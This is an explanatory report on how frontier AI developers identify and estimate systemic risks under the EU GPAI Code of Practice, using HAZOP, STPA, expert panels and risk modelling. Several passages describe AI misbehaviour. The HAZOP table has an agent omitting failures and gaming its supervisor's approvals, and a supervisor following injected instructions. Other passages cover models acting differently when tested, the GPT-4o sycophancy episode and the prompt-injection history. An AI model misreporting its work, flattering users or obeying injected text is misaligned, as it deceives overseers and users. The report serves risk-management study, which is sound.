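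Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject. The Code suggests qualifications such as a PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. If the field is too new for anyone to have three years' experience, the Code accepts equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a related field. This provision is useful for emerging risks, because a developer could otherwise claim that no qualified people existed.

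The Code requires adequate computing power, including for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but does not set an amount. Teams also need engineers who can find software faults and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. For example, a model that fails 30 of 100 hacking tasks, including 20 it refused to try, scores 70%, but a criminal who removes the refusals might get it to complete up to 90%.

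Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee whether the people in charge of risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this measure in light of two principles of EU law, proportionality and effectiveness (a rule should achieve its purpose in practice). A company that appoints a chief risk officer but gives the officer no computing power for tests would hardly satisfy the principle of effectiveness.

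### Illustration: a "similarly safe" upgrade

The relief for a "similarly safe or safer" model depends on comparing it with an earlier model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. Suppose a company fully assessed a chatbot model and sent the report to the AI Office. Six months later, it wants to release what it describes as a modest upgrade, which is slightly more accurate and can remember conversations with each user for a year.

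The older model must qualify as a reference, and it does because it has been through the full process, the developer knows its characteristics well, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Any model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify without a full assessment under the Code if it meets the other two conditions. This exception is a weakness for emerging risks, because perhaps nobody has looked for them in such a model.

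The developer then applies three conditions from Appendix 2.2. It must do this separately for each systemic risk, so the upgrade may be similarly safe for one risk but not for another.

1. After carrying out risk identification, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are quick standard tests, the new model does not score higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
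3. It knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

Three of the specified risks might come out as follows. Higher scores mean more dangerous capabilities.

| Risk | New scenario? | Score of old and new model | Relevant difference? | Similarly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
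| CBRN | No | 41% and 41% | No | Probably |
| Cyber offence | No | 52% and 60% | Better at writing code | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | 37% and 36% | Year-long memory | No |

The claim fails for harmful manipulation even though the new model scores slightly lower. A model that remembers a user for a year could gradually gain the user's trust and exploit personal details from months earlier. A benchmark of single conversations would not detect this. The developer can discover the problem only by thinking about what the new feature makes possible, so the first condition is especially important for emerging risks.

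The new model could be a few percentage points more capable on the CBRN benchmark even though the two models' scores are equal. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions and each model scores 41%, chance alone could account for a difference of about four percentage points either way, though giving both models the same questions usually narrows this range. Appendix 2.2 requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, so the developer should use more questions or repeat the test before relying on the equal scores.

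If the claim holds for CBRN, the developer saves some of the work:

- It does not need an independent external evaluation of that risk before release.
- It does not have to give external evaluators free access to study that risk after release.

It could also skip the routine six-monthly report, but only if the upgrade were similarly safe for every identified risk, which it is not.

Much of the work remains. The developer has already had to identify the upgrade's risks and write scenarios, since it cannot test the first condition without them. It must still run its own evaluations, although it can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. It must also monitor the model, report serious incidents, and justify the claim of similar safety in the model report. For cyber offence and harmful manipulation, the developer gets no relief under Appendix 2.

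The claim also stops being valid if new evidence shows that the older model's risks may be unacceptable, because that model can then no longer serve as a reference. The developer has up to six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time if the danger is serious, but the developer must still reopen an assessment after an incident or a new finding.

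A series of small upgrades could add up to a large increase in capability, even if no single step looks important. If each model is two points more capable than the last and serves as the reference for the next, the tenth upgrade is 20 points more capable than the original. The Code does not clearly rule out such a chain of comparisons. A careful developer would compare every upgrade with the last model it tested in full.

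### Information that rivals or governments hold

A developer cannot gather all the relevant information, and the most useful warning about a new risk may be in a competitor's unpublished test results. The Code does not require developers to know about these results, because it defines a similar model by reference to information "available to the Signatory". A developer therefore does not breach the Code by missing a near-disaster that a competitor kept secret.

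The Code is meant to make such information more widely available. In recital (e), signatories recognise that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure has advantages, and that cooperation may involve agreements to share information about risks. But the recital does not oblige them to make such agreements, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their failures private.

The AI Office is better placed to spread a warning because it receives incident reports from all signatories, but the Code does not require it to pass warnings on, and confidentiality rules protect what signatories submit. Near misses are especially likely to stay hidden because the Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents but none specifically for near misses. The Office may therefore learn of a near miss only when a developer updates its model report.

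The Scientific Panel could also issue warnings, but it is still new. It held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon might require questions whose answers are state secrets. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which test similar skills with material that is not secret. A proxy can show that a model has the general knowledge and reasoning for a task, but it may miss a gap that only an expert with security clearance would notice.

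Some developers may learn secret information from a government. The Code allows them to remove this information from the model report if national security laws that apply to them require it, but they must still consider it in their own assessment. If the US government warned an American company about a new weapons risk, for example, the AI Office might be unable to check how well the company had considered it.

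### The incentive not to look

Looking for new risks can be against a developer's short-term commercial interests. If the developer finds one, it may have to write scenarios, pay for tests, add safeguards and delay the release. The finding also makes the harm foreseeable for the developer in a later negligence case.

The Code counters this partly by requiring the search itself. The arrangement it presumes to be sufficient also includes at least one executive who supports and monitors risk management but is not responsible for research or products that may create the risk. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for an unbiased assessment, and no retaliation against staff who report risks to the authorities.

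These provisions help most when someone inside the company already suspects a problem. The indicators of a healthy culture are only examples, and a company can have excellent reporting channels but very few people searching for new risks. Executives who do not work on products may still own shares that rise in value when the company releases a model.

Outside testers do not share all of these incentives, and their findings are harder to suppress because the developer has limited power to delay publication. But external evaluations, like internal ones, concern the systemic risks the developer has identified. An evaluator the company asks to study cyberattacks may never examine how the model affects lonely users.

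Records are another way to check a developer's effort. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessments, so that they can provide this information to the AI Office on request. A useful record would include the developer's searches, their dates, and its reasons for stopping. If the developer missed a risk that later causes harm, it can use this record to show that it searched seriously, when it would otherwise find it difficult to prove that it searched at all.

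## How can a developer find a risk that is on no list?

A developer can read all the relevant research and still miss a risk that nobody has described. To find such a risk, it needs a technique for producing new ideas or a test that can reveal something it was not looking for. Most of the techniques come from older industries such as chemicals and aviation. The Code requires a "structured process" for identifying risks but lets the developer choose the technique. Frontier AI companies' frameworks mention workshops, discussions with experts and forecasting, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that none of the frameworks described a systematic method in detail.

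### Checking against a taxonomy

The easiest way is for the developer to compare its draft list with a taxonomy, which is a set of risks that researchers have sorted into categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a good place to start. In March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*), sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative) briefly describes each one. The developer can go through the subdomains, consider how its model could contribute to each, and add any risks it had overlooked.

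The repository's 1,725 entries include repeats. The researchers record each risk as its source presented it, so the same danger can appear many times. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and the number has grown because the team keeps adding frameworks.

A single framework is rarely enough. An earlier version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found that the average framework mentions only 8 of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covers 19.

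Taxonomies also lag behind the technology. The MIT AI Risk Repository made risks from interactions between AI agents a separate subdomain only in a 2025 update, and just 5% of the frameworks discussed them, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative later used a language model to compare its taxonomy with the laws and policies in AGORA, and these risks were again among those covered in the fewest documents.

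A taxonomy contains only risks that other people have already noticed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) repeats a warning from earlier research that taxonomies can seem more complete than they are.

### Working forward from a capability and back from a harm

The developer can work forward from something its new model can do, asking what could follow and which existing protections rely on that thing being difficult or expensive. For example, a model might be able to hold thousands of convincing phone conversations at once. Banks that recognise customers by their voices are an obvious concern. The emergency services are a less obvious one, because they can cope with prank calls only as long as each call takes up the caller's time. If one person could place 5,000 plausible calls in an hour, real callers might not get through.

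The technique produces chains from capability to harm, which the developer can turn into risk scenarios. It fails if testers have not discovered the capability. It also has no natural stopping point, since almost any capability leads to some harm if the chain is long enough.

A developer can work back from a harm to its causes. Engineers often do this with a fishbone diagram, which shows the harm as the fish's head and the possible causes as its bones. If the harm is that hospitals across a country cannot treat patients for a week, the causes might include a cyberattack, a faulty update, or hundreds of hospitals depending on one model that stops working. Each cause has causes of its own. For example, the hospitals may have stopped training staff to work on paper.

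A fishbone diagram is a good way to find new routes to a familiar harm, but it cannot find an unfamiliar one, because someone has to write the harm at the head of the fish before looking for its causes. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, whose work Ziosi and colleagues summarise, recommend fishbone diagrams for highly uncertain situations but not for causes that interact, as they do in competition between companies. If one company shortens its testing, its rivals may do the same, which puts more pressure on the first company.

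### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for ways a system could depart from its designers' intentions. Engineers at the British company ICI developed it in the 1960s for chemical plants. A team divides the design into sections and writes down what each section should do. It then applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For a pipe, these give "no flow", "more flow" and "reverse flow". For each deviation that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The guide words make people consider possibilities they might otherwise dismiss as silly.

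#### Illustration: an agent reports its results to a supervisor

Suppose an AI agent finishes a task and sends a complete, accurate report to a supervisor, who decides whether to approve the work. The supervisor may be a person or another AI model. Five guide words produce these risks:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent sends no report | It crashes after making its changes | Unapproved changes stay in place while the supervisor thinks the agent is still working |
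| More | The supervisor receives too many reports | Hundreds of agents report to one person | The supervisor approves work without checking it |
| Part of | The report leaves out failures | Training rewarded the agent for reporting success | The supervisor approves a method that failed nine times out of ten |
| As well as | The report contains something extra | The agent copied text from a web page with hidden instructions | An AI supervisor follows the instructions and passes them on to other agents |
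| Reverse | Information flows from the supervisor to the agent | The agent sees which reports win approval | The agent learns to write reports that pass, however bad the work is |

The second row shows that even honest reports can be dangerous. A supervisor who needs two minutes per report can read 240 in an eight-hour day. If 500 agents each send four reports a day, the supervisor can read only 12% of them. A developer that tested the model on its own would miss this problem, because it depends on how many agents each person supervises.

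*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists several ways groups of agents can fail, which allows a rough check of the example. The table includes communication failures and errors that spread from one agent to the next, but not monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same model share the same weakness. If the supervisor is a copy of the agent, it may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. HAZOP is weak at finding harms like this, which occur when everything works as designed. The report arrives on time and leaves nothing out, so none of the five guide words points to the problem.

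HAZOP also needs a design that does not change while the team studies it. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper about robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, argues that hazard analysis based on a fixed list of functions fails when users can ask for anything. The paper promotes its own alternative, but the criticism applies to general-purpose models too. HAZOP therefore works better on parts of a system that stay the same from task to task, such as the link between an agent and its supervisor.

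### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method, common in aviation and other high-hazard industries. It treats accidents as failures of control, so it can find dangers even when no component breaks. As Mylius describes it, STPA has four stages:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw a map of who controls what, including the commands and the feedback. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
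3. For each command, consider four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it and it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could cause each of these unsafe situations.

A command to withdraw a faulty model update could go wrong in several ways. Staff might never give it, because users' complaints go to a different team. They might give it when hospital software already depends on the new version, causing that software to fail. They might give it only after agents have copied the fault into other programs. Or they might end the withdrawal after a day, before finding the cause of the fault.

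The method takes a lot of work. A map with 25 commands leads to 100 questions in the third stage alone. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis, though they may share the blind spots of the model under study. The results also depend on the map. If customers have connected the model to their payroll systems and nobody at the developer knows, the analysis will leave payroll out.

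### Expert panels

A panel of experts can supply knowledge that the developer's own staff lack. In a Delphi study, a common format, experts answer questions separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and revise their answers. This makes it harder for the most senior or confident person to decide the result. A developer that wants to find new risks should ask each expert for a list before sharing its own, because otherwise the experts will mostly comment on the risks it has already listed.

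Panels are less useful if all the members have read the same papers and worked at the same companies. To find out how a model might affect schools, a developer would probably learn more from a few teachers than from another machine-learning researcher. Expert surveys designed to rank risks can help a developer set priorities, but are unlikely to reveal many new risks. One such survey, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, asked experts which AI risks they expect to cause the most severe harms.

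### Horizon scanning and the ISO guidance

Horizon scanning means regularly looking for early signs of change in places such as research papers, start-ups' products, security conferences and online forums. In September 2022, for example, an automated Twitter account that promoted remote work posted absurd statements after users told it to ignore its instructions. This trick, called prompt injection, became a serious security problem once companies gave models access to email and files, although it had looked like a prank at first.

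A scan should produce a watch list that gives the evidence for each item and the event that would make the developer look at it again. Much of this work finds nothing useful, and a scan cannot detect a development that the people involved in it have kept secret.

Guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers this kind of work. Under ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management, an organisation first defines the scope and criteria, then identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, and then treats them. In 2023, ISO added a technical specification for emerging risks, ISO/TS 31050.

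ISO/TS 31050 keeps the sequence but puts more weight on continuous intelligence, which means repeatedly collecting signs of change, interpreting them and passing the results to decision-makers. The specification also emphasises resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from disruption. To prepare for risks the search missed, a frontier AI developer could keep the previous model ready to restore and maintain a way to cut off an agent's access within minutes.

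ISO did not write either document specifically for frontier AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a company could count lost sales as a risk. Ziosi and colleagues rely more on a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Signatories of the Code recognise that they may be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover the Code's provisions. Following ISO/TS 31050 might therefore help a developer show that it searched properly, but it would not replace the steps in the Code.

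### Open-ended testing

Most of these techniques require someone to imagine the risk. Measure 3.2 of the Code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, also requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". A capability boundary is the point where a model can no longer do a task. An emergent property is an ability or tendency that no one deliberately trained the model to have. The measure does not set a minimum number of testers or hours.

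In open-ended testing, testers might give the model an unusual tool, a vague goal or a very long conversation, then read the transcripts and list anything odd. They can then turn each oddity into a test with a fixed set-up to measure how often it happens. Open-ended testing fails if the behaviour is very rare, if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test, or if nobody reading the transcripts realises that the behaviour is important.

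The Code ties this testing to risks already on the developer's list, but the results can also reveal others. If a tester studying cyberattacks notices that the model encourages users' delusions, the developer should treat this as a candidate risk.

#### Case 1: two copies of a model in conversation

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, analyses 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, in which two copies of the model talked to each other with almost no instructions. The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness, and often moved on to spiritual themes and expressions of gratitude. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations, about 96 times in each on average. This behaviour was unexpected, and Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to show it.

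In other tests, Anthropic gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and the same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. A friendly discussion of consciousness is not a systemic risk, but the result matters to a developer that wants AI agents to supervise one another, because two copies of a model may reinforce each other's tendencies until they lose track of the task.

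#### Case 2: a flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In a review the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI reported that the model had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily. Some expert testers had noticed a sign of the problem in informal testing, remarking that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI promised to give such impressions more weight and to add sycophancy to its tests.

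Researchers had described sycophancy years earlier, so this was a known risk that OpenAI had not measured before release. Companies also rarely publish how many hours of open-ended testing found nothing, so we cannot tell from two cases how often such testing works.

### Whether the techniques work

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these techniques helps frontier AI developers find more of the risks that later cause harm. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis might miss, but he bases this on a demonstration with one scenario, not a controlled comparison.

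The best experiment comes from another field. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods: fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident through combinations of failures, and failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through a system's components one by one. Twenty-one students, randomly divided into three equal groups, analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. STPA produced a wider range of safety requirements but took longer. The experiment was small, and it counted requirements, some of which may have been trivial, rather than accidents prevented.

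*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) adapts STPA to machine learning and reports that the adapted version found hazards that the original missed, though it was slower and more complex. The people who developed the adapted version also evaluated it.

According to Mylius, Google has also used STPA to analyse the reliability of one of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, and Google concluded that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". However, Google made this judgement with hindsight, and the service was not a frontier AI model.

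Improving on this is hard because nobody has a complete list of the real risks to compare the results with. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) discusses comparing the causes that analysts identified with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime, but notes that such studies are difficult in practice. They may be easier for AI models, which companies replace quickly. A developer could save a dated copy of its list when it releases a model, check a year later how many incidents the list had covered, and study the ones it missed. The result would only be approximate because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, incident databases tend to contain the events that attracted the most attention.

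Until there is better evidence, a developer has good reason to use several techniques, because they fail in different ways. But it cannot claim that any of them makes its list of risks complete.

### When to stop searching

A simple rule is to stop when further searches no longer reveal new risks. If the last three workshops, each with different people, added nothing important, a fourth probably won't add much either.

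The developer can also estimate how many risks it has missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Two teams search separately and then compare their lists. If team A finds a risks, team B finds b risks, and c risks are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / c

In the first row of this table, team B found 24 of team A's 40 risks, or 60%. If the 30 risks team B found are also about 60% of all the risks, there are about 50 in total.

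| Team A | Team B | On both lists | Estimated total | Found by either team | Estimated number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all risks are equally easy to find. But both teams will think of cyberattacks, and both may miss a risk that no researcher has considered, so the estimate will usually be too low. A small overlap is a good reason to keep searching, but a large one does not prove that the list is nearly complete.

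### Whether long lists dilute attention

Searching this widely takes time. If a safety team spent one hour on each entry in the MIT repository, it would use up about a year of one person's working time. The team could also miss a serious risk, such as biological weapons, if it appeared far down a long list.

The usual reply is that screening follows listing, so most candidates never need their own tests. Merging duplicates also shortens the list considerably.

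This reply is mostly right, but it depends on good screening. Emerging risks have little evidence behind them, so a hurried reviewer may reject the risks the search was meant to find. The developer can reduce this danger by keeping rejected candidates in its risk register, the record of the risks it has identified. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register also include the assumptions and methods behind the list, and every change to it. If the developer also records what evidence would change its mind, it can reconsider a risk it rejected in March when that evidence appears in June, without anyone having to think of the risk again.

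## How is the likelihood of an unprecedented event judged?

A frontier AI developer cannot estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, such as an AI agent shutting down a country's power grid, by counting past cases, as insurers do with car crashes. It has to use other evidence, such as what people know about the separate steps that would lead to the event, what experts expect, how fast models are improving and how often the model fails in tests. All of this evidence can be misleading, so the developer also has to decide how large an error to allow for.

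### What the Code requires

Six measures of the Code deal with this judgement.

| Measure | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Write scenarios for each systemic risk, in an appropriate number and level of detail |
| 3.3 | Model the risk on the basis of those scenarios, using methods that are at least state of the art |
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers, words or a mixture |
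| 4.1 | Set criteria for an acceptable risk and apply them with a safety margin |
| 7.2 | Explain in the model report why the risks are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions this explanation would fail |
| 1.1 | Estimate in the framework when one of its models will pass the highest risk tier that its models have reached so far |

Samwald and colleagues give "moderate" as an example of an estimate under Measure 3.4, so a single word can be an acceptable format. But the method used to reach the estimate must be at least state of the art, and choosing a word in a short meeting would probably not qualify. It is harder to tell which methods do qualify because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI.

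The conditions in Measure 7.2 are useful only if someone can observe whether they have been met. Suppose a developer considers its model acceptable because a novice cannot complete a cyberattack with the model's help. A good condition would be that an outside tester with no hacking experience completes one with that help. "If the risk increases significantly" would be a poor condition, because the developer could always deny that it had been met.

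The dates in Measure 1.1 can be ranges or probability distributions, and the developer must justify them and disclose its assumptions. Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so a developer that expects to pass a tier in three months may have to prepare safeguards now, while one that expects to pass it in three years can wait. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer late dates.

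The AI Office discussed these forecasts with the taskforce of signatories in spring 2026. The Code allows signatories to use surveys and joint forecasts with other providers, which would make it harder for one company to choose a convenient date.

### Breaking a scenario into steps

People find it hard to give a sensible probability for a whole catastrophe, but they may know something about each step. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore divide a scenario into parts that experts can estimate separately. For attacks by criminals or states, the calculation is

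expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack usually succeeds only if several steps succeed. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the steps, the probability of success is

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂)

The developer makes the calculation once without AI, to get a baseline, and once with AI. The difference is the model's contribution to the risk, often called uplift. The following figures for ransomware attacks on hospitals are invented.

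| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Probability of getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
| Probability of gaining administrator rights, once inside | 50% | 60% |
| Probability of avoiding detection, with those rights | 40% | 50% |
| Probability of destroying the backups, if undetected | 50% | 60% |
| Successful attacks per year | 6 | 32.4 |
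| Damage per successful attack | €5 million | €5 million |
| Expected damage per year | €30 million | €162 million |

None of the estimates rises by more than half, but the expected damage is more than five times higher because the increases multiply. Errors multiply too, so if the developer overestimates each of the six changed numbers by 20%, its result will be about three times what it should be.

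The word "given" in the formula matters because criminals who can gain administrator rights are probably also better than average at avoiding detection. If 20% of all attackers could avoid detection, but 40% of those with administrator rights could, a developer that used the 20% figure would underestimate the damage by half.

Safeguards raise the same problem. Suppose two filters each miss one dangerous request in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one dangerous request in 10,000. If the same trick gets past both, they could both miss close to one in 100. Murray and his co-authors mention this difficulty when discussing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Simple ways of combining the claims in a safety case often assume that the claims are independent. Even when they are, overall confidence falls quickly as claims are added. Twenty independent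 claims that are each 99% certain have an 82% chance of all being true.

A chain of steps also describes only one route to harm. Adding steps to a scenario tends to lower its probability, which can look reassuring, but the total risk includes every other route, even those nobody has written down. A developer should therefore calculate the probability of a group of scenarios rather than present one detailed scenario as the whole risk.

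The method suits some risks better than others. Murray and colleagues designed it for the Code's four specified risks and do not claim that it works for diffuse ones, such as labour market disruption, where harm builds up through many effects over time.

### Asking experts and pooling their answers

Records can supply some of the numbers in a model, but experts have to estimate the rest. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part in a version of the Delphi method:

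1. Each expert worked alone. For each uncertain number, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the truth lay between them. The experts repeated this for five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest task that an AI could complete in a hacking test. That made 50 sets of answers per expert.
2. The experts met online to discuss their reasons. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, led the discussion.
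3. Each expert gave a final set of estimates, again alone.
4. A computer turned each expert's answers into probability curves. It then picked an expert at random, drew a value from each of that expert's curves and calculated the total damage. Many repetitions produced a range of possible results. This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation.

The computer used one expert's curves at a time because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage. Mixing different experts' answers would have partly cancelled out these tendencies and made the range look too narrow.

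The way a developer combines experts' estimates can change the result considerably. Suppose three experts put the yearly probability of an attack at 1%, 2% and 30%. The median is 2%, but the mean is 11%. The third expert's estimate accounts for most of the mean, yet the median would be the same if that estimate were only 3%. Murray and his co-authors gave every expert equal weight, so the average of their simulated results behaves like the mean. A developer should choose the rule before it sees the estimates, or it could pick whichever result it prefers.

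#### How far the estimates differed

The experts agreed more closely about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while damage has no such limit.

The experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts hardly made this adjustment. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline figure, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

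The nine risk models need thousands of estimates, so the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different experts. For the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the simulation multiplies the estimates together, the predicted increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with Claude's.

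The results for all nine attacks come from the language model's estimates. For seven attacks, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage. For the other two, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, it appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead attackers or get in their way. But Murray and colleagues found that its ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which left out some of the largest losses and lowered the average. The apparent fall in risk may therefore be partly a side effect of the method.

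The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Their baseline data are also incomplete, because attackers rarely reveal failed attempts and victims often keep successful attacks quiet. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. If two experts' totals differ by a factor of ten, a developer can trace the difference to, say, their estimates of the number of criminal groups, and look for better evidence on that number.

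### Extrapolating a trend

A developer that has to estimate when its models will reach the next risk tier can extrapolate from a measured trend. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have increased in 2024.

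Suppose a developer's best model can complete tasks that take a person 10 hours, and its next tier begins at 80 hours, or two working weeks. That is eight times today's level, so three doublings will reach it.

| Doubling time | Level after 7 months | Time until the tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 34 hours | 12 months |
| 7 months | 20 hours | 21 months |

At the four-month pace, the model reaches the tier just within the 12 months that the Code allows between framework reviews. At the seven-month pace, it reaches the tier nine months after the review. Two developers with the same model and tier could therefore reach different conclusions about how urgently they need new safeguards, only because one used a longer stretch of past data.

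The developer could report a range of 12 to 21 months, rather than choose one pace, and say what evidence would narrow it. If a model can handle 34-hour tasks after seven months, that would be strong evidence for the faster trend, so the developer could bring the next review forward.

The position of the tier is also uncertain, but that matters less here, because an error of a factor of two shifts the date by only four to seven months. If the danger begins at 40 hours instead of 80, the model reaches that level one doubling earlier, after 8 months at the faster pace or 14 at the slower one.

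A trend line has other weaknesses. Progress may slow if developers run short of money, chips or data, or accelerate if AI does more of the research. The test may become too easy to show how much better new models are. A model that can complete longer tasks will not necessarily cause more harm, because an attacker may still lack equipment or a way to avoid the police. A developer can use a trend to help estimate when a capability will arrive, but needs a risk model to estimate what people will do with it.

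### What a clean test record proves

Developers often test a model many times for a dangerous behaviour and never see it. This is good evidence that the behaviour is not common, but weak evidence that it is very rare.

Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level, the developer sets this probability to 5%:

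(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a million runs after release would produce 10,000 failures. The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating this upper limit, which is about 3/n after n runs without a failure. A developer would need about three million runs without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

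Even this limit depends on the test runs being independent and similar to real use. If the model behaves better because it recognises the test, or if all 300 runs use slight variations of one prompt, the true rate could be much higher than 1%.

The same calculation applies to history. If nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in 50 years, and the probability was the same each year, it could still have been as high as about 6% a year. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of one. But attackers in those years did not have today's models, so a developer cannot assume that the bound still holds.

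The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a design meets this standard through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore combine data on individual parts with an analysis of how the parts could fail together. AI developers can do the same when they divide a scenario into steps, but they have much less data on each step.

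### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

The best-known check on expert forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit. In 2022, it asked superforecasters and specialists to predict AI progress and other developments, and later compared their predictions with what happened. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that both groups underestimated AI progress.

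| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average for this and three other AI results that occurred | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The forecasters gave low probabilities to all four results, which suggests that they underestimated the pace of progress. One surprise alone would not prove a forecaster wrong, since events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen. The four results are not fully independent, because the same general advance in language models contributed to all of them.

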